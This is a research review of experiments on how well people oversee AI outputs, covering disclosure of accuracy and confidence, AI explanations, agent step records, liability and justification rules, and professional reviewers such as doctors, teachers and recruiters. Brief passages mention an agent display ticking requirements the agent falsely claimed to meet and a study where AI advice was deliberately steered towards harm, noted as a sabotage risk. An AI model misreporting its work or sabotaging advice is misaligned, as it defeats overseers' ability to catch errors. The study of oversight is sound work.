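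Visibility made workers reject more advice, but it didn't make them better at choosing which advice to reject. The advice they rejected was about as good as the advice they kept following. The AI was right about 30 percentage points more often than the Upwork control group's first answers. The two could differ in accuracy only where they disagreed, which was on about 48% of the images, so the AI was right about 62 points more often on those images. Rejecting 4.3 more recommendations per 100 images at random would therefore lose about 2.7 correct answers, which matches the workers' actual loss. Almog reached the same conclusion by simulating random overrides in the control group.

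Some of the extra recommendations that workers rejected were wrong, so visibility probably raised the error detection rate, but many more were right. If the AI were less accurate than its reviewers, the same reluctance to switch to its recommendations could improve the results.

The Upwork workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose whether a sentence in their public feedback would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their judgement. In the control group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of treated workers, who read that the feedback would also report whether their AI use was above average. The treated workers' instructions also suggested that heavy AI use might worry employers and that the chosen sentence could help, which may have prompted some of the difference.

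Half the treated Upwork workers also learned, as reassurance, that the specialist knew about their strong record on the site, but they switched no more often than the others. Some said that the reassurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

These experiments show the effect of adding a count of how often someone followed the AI. They don't show that being answerable for results is harmful, because the specialist saw the Upwork control group's accuracy too. An organisation could leave that count out of performance reviews and score accuracy on audited cases or planted errors instead. The Prolific result may depend partly on the low stakes, since losing 2.7 points of accuracy cost a participant only about 14 cents on average. The effect in that study was also larger among ethnic minority participants, but this difference didn't appear in the larger Upwork experiment.

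### Liability and random audits

Liability for accepted errors could push reviewers the same way. In the pay formula from Holstein and colleagues, a penalty for any wrong final answer makes a reviewer more careful without favouring her own answer over the AI's. The reviewer in the earlier example earns 6p per right answer and is right 85% of the time at an effort worth 1p. If she pays a 6p penalty only when she accepts a wrong AI answer, she should accept only answers with at least an 84% chance of being right. If the penalty is 12p, the cut-off rises to 89%, so she rejects some AI answers that are more likely to be right than her own.

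Liability for overrides would have the opposite effect. If a reviewer expects more blame for overriding a correct answer than for accepting a wrong one, accepting is safer. Almog cites research by Alex Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations partly protect judges' reputations when the judges make visible mistakes.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* measures this kind of blame. Participants read about a fictional legal recommendation that turned out badly, then judged how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were. They had no AI output to check, so the study can inform what a reviewer might fear, but it does not measure how that fear would affect the number of errors she catches.

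An experimenter could measure the second effect by charging one group for accepted errors, another for all final errors, and a third for nothing. Everyone would start with the same balance, and the first two groups would face charges of the same size. If liability for accepted errors only makes people defensive, the first group should have a lower criterion than the second but not a higher sensitivity.

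The effect of random audits can be tested separately by comparing a charge of 6p per error on every answer with a charge of 60p per error on a random tenth of answers. The average charge is the same, so if people catch fewer errors under the second rule, they probably underestimate or ignore the small chance of an audit. The auditor should choose cases after the reviewer has finished, and should include answers the reviewer accepted as well as those they overrode. Otherwise, reviewers could avoid scrutiny by accepting everything.

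### Testing a justification rule

A fair test of required justification randomly assigns participants to four groups. One group writes reasons only for overriding the AI, one only for accepting its output, one for both and one for neither. All four groups see the same outputs, and the three that write reasons know that the same person will read them and that the consequences will be the same.

The effort of writing should move the criterion even if it doesn't make anyone more skilled. Suppose reviewers earn 6p for each right answer in a true-or-false task. If writing a reason costs effort worth w(override) for an override and w(accept) for an acceptance, a reviewer should object when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds

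½ + [w(override) − w(accept)]/(2 × 6p)

The table assumes that each required reason takes effort worth 2p, that the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and that everyone has the control group's d' of 1.53 from the earlier example.

| Reasons required for | Objects if chance of error exceeds | c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1.43 | 25% | 1.4% |
| Overrides only | 67% | 1.88 | 13% | 0.4% |
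| Acceptances only | 33% | 0.98 | 42% | 4.0% |
| Both | 50% | 1.43 | 25% | 1.4% |

Requiring reasons only for overrides halves the detection rate in this example, although the reviewers are just as good at recognising errors. Requiring them only for acceptances looks like an improvement when judged by detections alone, but it nearly triples false alarms. If writing makes people think more carefully, d' should rise too. Comparing "both" with "neither" would show this most clearly, because the effort of writing favours neither choice in those groups. If d' rose to 2 in the group that justifies both, its detection rate would be 46% and its false-alarm rate 1.8%.

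The experimenter should specify two comparisons in advance: c between the "overrides only" and "neither" groups, and d' between the "both" and "neither" groups. With four wrong outputs per person and the earlier correlation of 0.2, detecting the predicted drop from 25% to 13% would take about 66 people per group. Detecting a change in d' would usually take more people.

The groups would also spend very different amounts of time writing. If each reason takes 20 seconds, the overrides-only rule adds about six minutes per 1,000 outputs in this example, while the acceptances-only rule adds over five hours. Requiring both adds more than five and a half hours, about two-thirds of the time a second reviewer would need at 30 seconds per output. Adding a group that spends 20 more seconds on each output without writing anything would show whether any benefit comes from writing reasons or only from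 the extra time.

Reviewers can also avoid the effort of writing a reason by pasting the same sentence every time. The experimenter should therefore record how long each reason took to write and how often its wording was repeated. Rejecting repeated reasons during the task would change the rule, so the experimenter should do that only if the organisation would too.

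## What reviewers are told about the AI and its reasoning

An organisation can also tell its reviewers how often the AI is right or how sure it is about a particular case. It can show them the evidence, arguments or steps behind an answer, and tell them afterwards which of their decisions were right. Most of these disclosures change how often people accept the AI's output, but that alone doesn't make them useful.

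A useful disclosure reduces acceptance of wrong outputs more than of right ones. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 20 percentage points. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, then in 1,000 outputs reviewers will catch 20 more errors and reject 180 more correct answers. If it is wrong 80% of the time, they will catch 160 more errors and reject 40 more correct answers. The warning is harmful at the lower error rate and helpful at the higher one, even though it doesn't help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones. A disclosure that makes people more trusting should raise acceptance of right outputs more than of wrong ones.

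Passing this test doesn't prove that reviewers got better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. In the earlier example, the treated group's acceptance was 15 points lower than the control group's on wrong outputs and 11 points lower on right ones, yet sensitivity (d') barely changed. Experimenters should therefore report acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs, and then check whether sensitivity rose.

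### How often the AI is right

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people don't know how good their AI adviser is. The 545 participants, recruited on Prolific, each read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in each transcript, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. They earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was right.

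The guesses came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of the 132 transcripts in the collection. The researchers created a poor, a middling and a good adviser by choosing which transcripts people saw. These advisers were right on one, two and three transcripts out of five, respectively, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. About half the people with each adviser learned its score before deciding whether to switch, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy.

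People who had the poor adviser without knowing its score ended up significantly less accurate than they had been on their own. Those who knew the score relied on it less and avoided the loss. The middling adviser didn't improve accuracy whether or not people knew its score. The good adviser did in both cases, and people relied on it to a similar extent. (Someone who knew that the poor adviser was usually wrong could have used its guess to rule a contestant out, but participants could only keep their own answer or take the AI's.)

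Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how many of the five guesses they thought the AI had got right. In their view, people relied on bad advice because they expected the weaker AI advisers to be more accurate than they were. If so, an accuracy figure matters most when it contradicts what reviewers already assume.

Both groups saw the same transcripts and the same guesses, so the comparison isolates the effect of knowing the score. But everyone with the poor adviser saw the same four AI errors, so the result is based on very few items. The score also described exactly the five guesses on the screen, and no organisation has such precise information about future cases.

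An overall score can only make a reviewer more or less willing to accept all of an AI's outputs, and can't help her work out which ones are wrong. That effect was enough here because four of the poor adviser's five guesses were wrong. Telling reviewers that an AI is right 95% of the time would probably make them accept more of its errors as well as more of its correct answers, although overall accuracy might still rise.

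### How sure the AI is about a case

A confidence score can direct reviewers' attention to likely errors, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker rate each sentence 50 times and used the share of correctly formatted ratings that agreed with the majority as its confidence. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

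The AI fact-checker's confidence worked well for deciding whether people or the AI should judge a sentence. Across 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone 75.1%. But on the 280 difficult sentences from the bonus experiment, where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

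Showing the score to people was less successful. Some raters saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw its confidence as a word and a number, such as "low (65%)". On sentences that the AI got wrong, raters who saw the confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters (p = 0.042), while those who saw only the verdict did not. The researchers didn't report a direct comparison of the two aided groups on those sentences, so this doesn't establish that the score made things worse, but it didn't protect people from following the AI's mistakes.

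A simple reason why it might not is that all 280 sentences had a confidence between 50% and 62%, so the score was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Once an organisation has used confidence to choose the cases that people see, the score gives them little further information, as in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

### Evidence without a verdict

The most informative part of the DeepMind study compares the effects of showing people different amounts of the AI fact-checker's work on these 280 difficult sentences. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim in the sentence, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups, averaging 72 people each, either nothing from the AI or one of nine versions of its output. Everyone who saw AI output read that it could be wrong and that they should be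 critical of it.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

The last figure can be calculated from the other two in its row, because the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences. Raters who saw everything did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, despite the accuracy bonus described earlier.

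Each sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so when the AI was wrong, raters who were also wrong had nearly always given the same answer. The exceptions were raters who said they couldn't assess the sentence, which also counted as wrong. Quotations therefore raised agreement with the AI by eight points when it was right and slightly lowered agreement when it was wrong. Compared with no assistance, showing raters the quotations, reasoning and verdicts together raised agreement by about 15 points when the AI was right and 16 points when it was wrong, so the full output mostly made people more willing to agree. If disagreeing with a wrong verdict counts as a detection, d' (a measure of how well raters distinguished wrong verdicts from right ones) is roughly 0.85 for unaided raters, 1.18 with quotations and 0.95 with the full output.

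The AI may find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotations can still reach the right answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest is why quotations did no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong. If the rater also sees the AI's reasoning, she sees the wrong conclusion with citations attached. When she checks them, she will find real quotations from real websites, which may reassure her even though they don't support the conclusion.

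Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations gained about seven points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. Showing them would therefore help overall only if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, assuming people respond the same way to a better AI.

The harm from the verdicts is better established than the benefit from the quotations. Because the study compared nine versions of the assistance with no assistance, a cautious test of significance requires a p-value below about 0.006. The fall in accuracy when raters saw everything and the AI was wrong meets that threshold (p < 0.001), but the overall gain from quotations doesn't (p = 0.023). Quotations also slowed raters down. Raters took longest with search results alone, and their accuracy was 68.7%, barely above that of unaided raters.

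### Arguments for and against the answer

An explanation usually supports the AI's answer, so a reviewer who reads it sees only the case for that answer. This matters because of confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. An obvious remedy is to show reviewers the best case for each possible answer.

In the DeepMind study, one group saw the fact-checker argue both that the sentence was accurate and that it wasn't. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, not significantly different from unaided raters. The arguments neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored them. The arguments contained about twice as much text as the next longest version, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

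*Confirmation bias* tested the idea with people who could also question the AI. The 192 participants, recruited on Prolific, each answered four hard two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave the probability that each answer was right, then chatted with an older OpenAI model and revised their probabilities. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the chat.

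Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI's direct answer. Participants who read both arguments finished at 73% and those who didn't at 69%, but the arguments didn't significantly affect how much overall accuracy improved. The arguments made people move less towards the AI's answer, and participants who had read them were more accurate when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned that last analysis, so it needs repeating.

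A planned analysis tested whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, which is very close to the test for a useful disclosure. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.48). The arguments may therefore have made people more reluctant to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The probabilities people gave were also less accurate overall, probably because they had become less confident in an AI that was usually right.

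Some people found errors by questioning the AI. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the AI had supported the right answer, so the participant had no error to catch. In another 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. This method would fail against an AI that made consistent mistakes.

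Participants had far more time in the second study in *Confirmation bias*. The 106 participants, freelancers hired through Upwork, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up. For a question about which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the list included checking the verb in each.

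The lists didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them and 75% for the AI. An unplanned analysis found that people with the lists moved less towards the AI's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong. This was partly because the lists were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

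The research also made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those offered $15 for each correct answer. They had already read a plausible argument, so finding a page that supported any part of it may have made them more certain.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing the AI's answer, and they also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more, and two people (90% and 88%) beat all 106 who had seen the answer. Anyone who always copied the AI would score 75%, so seeing its answer may have helped the weak researchers and held back the strong ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

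*Confirmation bias* also re-examined a more hopeful 2022 experiment, led by Samuel Bowman, in which people working with an AI did better than either the AI or people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well overall by answering what they knew and copying the AI on the rest. This strategy requires no skill at judging the AI's arguments, and it stops working once the AI knows everything its reviewers know.

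### A record of the AI's steps

Some AI systems, called agents, carry out tasks that take many steps, such as comparing prices across several websites. They usually leave a record of their actions in text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check these records, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser.

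In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and reviewed the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. Participants complained that the records were long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

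The second study tried three shorter summaries. People recognised 39% of wrong outputs with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that included citations, and 65% with a checklist. The checklist set out what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family wanted no guest passes. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who missed errors often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the agent's plan won't reveal that it misread a page while following a sensible plan.

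For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the existing display and four with the new one. Half the outputs were wrong.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong outputs caught (calculated) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
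| Right outputs rejected (calculated) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new display had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The averages they report imply that people caught the same number of errors with both displays, and that the four-point difference in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms with the new one.

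The time saving is promising but uncertain, since its confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague to check it. The display may have contributed to this rise by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Participants could use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Many said they wouldn't do this in ordinary use.

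### Learning from past decisions

In the experiment by the researcher who wrote for The Parliament Magazine, several rounds of practice didn't teach people when to reject an AI's advice. If practice did teach this, reviewers might not need to be told much about the AI.

Practice can teach people to reject bad advice only if they find out which advice was bad, and even then a few rounds aren't enough. In twenty outputs, an AI that is right 90% of the time makes two mistakes on average, and one that is right 80% of the time makes four. But about a fifth of the time, the less accurate AI makes two or fewer. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, one sentence giving the adviser's score helped people reject bad advice, which a short period of practice can't do reliably.

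Longer experience doesn't necessarily change how people respond to advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces over 160 rounds. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the AI's advice.) In each round, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether the AI rated "over" or "under" more likely, and gave a new estimate. About half knew the AI's overall accuracy and how often it answered "over" and "under" for each age group. The others knew neither.

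People who were already nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, they changed their estimates more than people who had been unsure. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the unsure people should usually change theirs more. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups and classifies a person as under 21. Someone who was 50% sure that the person was over 21 should drop to 20%, while someone who was 95% sure should drop only to about 83%.

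Kovach and colleagues found this pattern in both groups, in different rounds, and whether the AI was right or wrong. Knowing the AI's accuracy didn't make people respond as the rule predicts. The pattern suggests that a wrong recommendation can make an overseer less sure of a correct judgement she was confident in. She might still make the same decision, because someone whose confidence falls from 95% to 70% still thinks the person is over 21.

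By a later round of the DeepMind study, the raters had practised on this and similar fact-checking tasks, and the accuracy of those working alone had risen from 67.3% to 74.1% on the difficult sentences. Some of that rise may be because weaker raters had left. Quotations no longer gave these raters a significant advantage. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those working alone (p = 0.004). A display that does little harm to beginners may therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

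Practice also makes one of the study's main results harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues report that combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of people who saw quotations gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people worked alone. But the people with quotations took part later, when many had more experience. In the last round, where both groups worked at the same stage, the combination was 90.5% accurate and people alone were 90.3% accurate.

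An experimenter could test whether feedback helps by randomly assigning people to three groups for 100 practice outputs. One group would learn the right answer after each decision, another only the AI's overall accuracy, and the third nothing. All three would then review a second set without feedback, since feedback can make people less watchful when errors are rare. If people learn from feedback only how often the AI is wrong, the first two groups should have a similar criterion and the same d'. If they also learn what the AI's errors look like, the first group's d' should be higher.

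A fourth group could receive the incomplete feedback that many organisations have. Loan officers, for example, would learn which approved loans went bad but never which rejected applicants would have repaid. They might then become more suspicious of the AI's approvals without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

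## How laboratory participants differ from professional overseers

Suppose online workers catch 40% of an AI's errors under one review rule and 50% under another. A hospital's doctors might catch 65% under the first rule and 75% under the second. The experiment's results would then underestimate the doctors' detection rates but still rank the rules correctly. If the two rules cost the same, the hospital needs only the ranking to choose between them.

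The ranking of two review rules is more likely to carry over from online workers to doctors than the accuracy measured under each rule, because anything that helps or hinders doctors equally under both rules leaves the difference between the rules unchanged. But the ranking can reverse if a rule's effect depends on something that differs between the groups. Suppose a rule makes reviewers override the AI in ten more of the cases where they disagree with it, and either the reviewer or the AI is right in each case. Online workers who are right in 30% of their disagreements would gain three correct answers and lose seven, while doctors who are right in 60% would gain six and lose four.

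The evidence is mixed on whether the measures that work best for laboratory participants also work best for professionals. Making people decide before they see the AI's answer produced similar patterns of results among online workers judging meals and veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Holding participants accountable reduced errors in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's simulated flights, but a similar treatment had no significant effect on trained pilots. The tasks also differed in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of using professionals.

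### What could change a result

| Difference | Typical laboratory participant | Professional overseer | The laboratory detection rate is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Little | Years of training | Too low |
| Expected error rate | High, since the study is about mistakes | Low, if the AI is usually right | Too high |
| Stakes | Pence | Harm to patients or customers | Too low |
| Workload | One short task | A full day with interruptions | Too high |
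| Length of service | One session | Months or years | Too high or too low |
| Career consequences | None | Promotion, blame, liability | Too high or too low |
| Self-selection | Volunteers | Whoever has the job | Too high |

These differences are tendencies, and a particular experiment can reverse them. An experiment that allows ten seconds per photograph imposes a heavier workload than many offices do. A participant paid for accuracy can also have more at stake personally than a loan officer on a fixed salary, who earns the same whether or not she catches an error.

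Over months on the job, a reviewer may learn where the AI tends to fail, or she may get out of the habit of checking. She also has a career to consider. She will object to the AI less than a laboratory participant would if her managers blame people for overriding it, and more if heavy use of AI makes her look incompetent, as the freelancers in Almog's experiment seem to have feared.

Recruiting professionals doesn't remove self-selection. For *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians from 21.5% of the country's clinics. That is a large sample for a study of doctors, but doctors who answer a survey about diagnosis may be more curious or less busy than those who don't.

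Some of these differences make laboratory participants better than professionals at detecting errors and others make them worse, so an experimenter can't simply add a correction to the laboratory figure. Some can also change which procedures or incentives work best. For example, a bonus for independent checking is more useful when reviewers know enough to correct the errors they find.

### Students and professionals in economics

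Economists have argued for decades about whether students behave like the people their theories describe. In 2004, Glenn Harrison and John List proposed a classification of experiments that helps to show where differences could arise. A conventional laboratory experiment gives students an abstract task. An artefactual field experiment gives much the same task to people from outside the university, such as traders. A framed field experiment also uses realistic tasks, goods or information. In a natural field experiment, people do their ordinary work without knowing they are in a study.

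Guillaume Fréchette reviewed experiments in which students and professionals took part in similar laboratory games, and found that the two groups' results usually supported the same broad conclusions. This is some reassurance about using students as participants, but less for studies of AI review than for economics. Most laboratory games about bargaining or markets are deliberately abstract, so professionals get little chance to use their professional knowledge, whereas checking a diagnosis depends heavily on it.

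### Doctors on a task first given to internet users

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested doctors on a task that Vinas and colleagues had earlier given to anonymous internet users. Participants imagined treating 60 patients for a fictitious disease. Labels described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, participants chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the researchers had programmed the same recovery rates for both groups, but participants had to work this out from the outcomes.

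In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The right answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. The doctors had left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they had little to compare the treated ones with.

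In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The doctors rated it at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest.

The internet users had made the same mistakes. This suggests that medical training alone doesn't protect people from being misled by wrong labels, but the two groups aren't directly comparable because the researchers told only the doctors that the labels came from an AI. The disease was also invented, so the doctors couldn't use their knowledge of real ones. Vinas and colleagues point out that most doctors learn to follow tested classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and the instructions didn't describe this one as experimental. They suggest that doctors with research training might do better.

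### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in her own subject, already graded 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half read that an AI had. A list beside the exercise marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then gave her own grade.

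Teachers only had to count the correct answers to work out the fair grade. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade, so a teacher who left the grade of 5 unchanged was three points off.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Lenient grade (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

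When the grade was harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label than under the colleague label, after adjusting for the teachers' county, subject and other characteristics. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50, or roughly 8% to 36%. Without adjustment, the difference was 14%.

When the grade was lenient, the label made no significant difference. But the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the label could have done as much harm as it did with harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report that a model combining both scenarios finds a significant difference between them. But a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives a p-value of about 0.15, so this difference is less certain than the effect on harsh grades.

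Whether a grade is attributed to an AI or a colleague also matters less than the grade itself. Even when the grade supposedly came from a colleague, teachers left almost half of a harsh error and about two-thirds of a lenient one uncorrected. Replacing the AI with a human grader would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

The AI label had its largest effects on harsh grades among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who reported high technological literacy (0.49), teachers under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). It had little effect among older teachers, science teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the groups may not really differ. If they do, organisations may be making a mistake when they choose the staff most confident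 with technology as overseers.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers accepted harsh AI grades because harshness made the AI seem able and responsible. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when it was harsh, though the gap was smaller than with lenient grades. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports an interview in which Rigissa Megalokonomou said her most surprising finding was the difference between what teachers said about AI and what they did. That difference is another reason not to rely on trust questionnaires.

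The experiment doesn't give a detection rate that an organisation could use. Every grade teachers saw was wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. Each teacher reviewed one exercise, and the only incentive was a €0.50 charity donation for completing the survey. Goulas and colleagues add that real grading is more ambiguous and often rushed, which could increase or reduce teachers' reliance on the AI.

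### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none, and they knew which they had. The recruiters earned more for choosing better candidates.

Hiring decisions, like lending decisions, rarely have a known correct answer. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics. He told the recruiters to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, so he could score every decision against a test result. This made the task somewhat less realistic, since recruiters normally look for much more than mathematical ability.

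Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and more often chose whichever candidate the AI recommended. Dell'Acqua's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking always reveals the truth but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.8. If the AI's judgment of a candidate is 75% likely to be right, relying on it is worth 0.75, so she checks. If it is 85% likely to be right, relying on it is worth 0.85, so she accepts it without checking, and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

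The worse AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters, who improved on its advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had the better AI. An experiment with novices might therefore have shown little or no such advantage. Because experience changed which AI worked better with people, results from novices may be misleading about how AIs rank, as well as about how well people perform with them.

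This result alone doesn't justify buying a worse AI, because an organisation would also have to compare the recruiters' decisions with those of the better AI working alone, and nobody could do better than the perfect AI. Because recruiters knew how good their AI was, the experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the AI's quality from the effect of being told about it.

### Doctors given bad advice

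The neurocritical care preprint that Hudes describes also had known answers, because the researchers had chosen in advance which decisions to steer towards harm. Physicians made the harmful choice in 49.4% of those decisions, but only two of the 225 noticed the manipulation. Many of them must therefore have rejected bad advice without suspecting that anyone had tampered with it. The first result is relevant to patient safety, and both are relevant to the risk of sabotage.

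The rate of harmful choices was 47 percentage points lower with good advice than with bad advice. That gap combines the harm from bad advice with any help from good advice, and separating them would require a group without AI.

Training doesn't seem to stop AI errors from misleading physicians. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Its suggestions contained planted, clinically significant errors for some physicians and no errors for the others. About 70% consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

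Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct explanations didn't significantly help. Physicians were also vulnerable to bad advice, but the experiments used different cases and scores, so they don't show which group was more vulnerable.

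Professionals can also rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, which makes agreement between the two seem more meaningful than it is.

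These results don't necessarily conflict. A doctor who follows some advice and rejects some could seem to rely on the AI too much in an experiment where all the advice is harmful, and too little in one where most of it is good. To show whether professionals trust the AI too much, an experiment needs to include both right and wrong advice in known proportions.

### Hiring and lending with biased advice

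The largest experiment on professionals comes from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that was either fair or discriminatory. The researchers also interviewed participants and held workshops with them.

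The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research group, reports that overseers were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair. A fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but didn't eliminate it. In an earlier summary, the Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. These findings can both be true if overseers followed the advice fairly rarely but equally often with both kinds of AI.

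These results concern discrimination across many decisions, so they don't provide a detection rate for individual errors. A bank can find that its staff approve fewer loans for women without knowing which refusals were wrong. An experimenter who wants known answers could show some participants the same application with only the applicant's gender changed, and have the AI reject only one version. If the standard is equal treatment, at least one of the AI's answers must be wrong. The experimenter would have to decide beforehand whether the application deserves a loan to know which one.

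### Why AI reviewers are poor stand-ins

Experiments that use a language model as the overseer can be badly misleading about what people will do. They are tempting because professionals are expensive and busy, while the 564 sessions in Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers would have cost $9.27 at list prices. Where an organisation plans to have one AI check another, such an experiment tests that arrangement directly.

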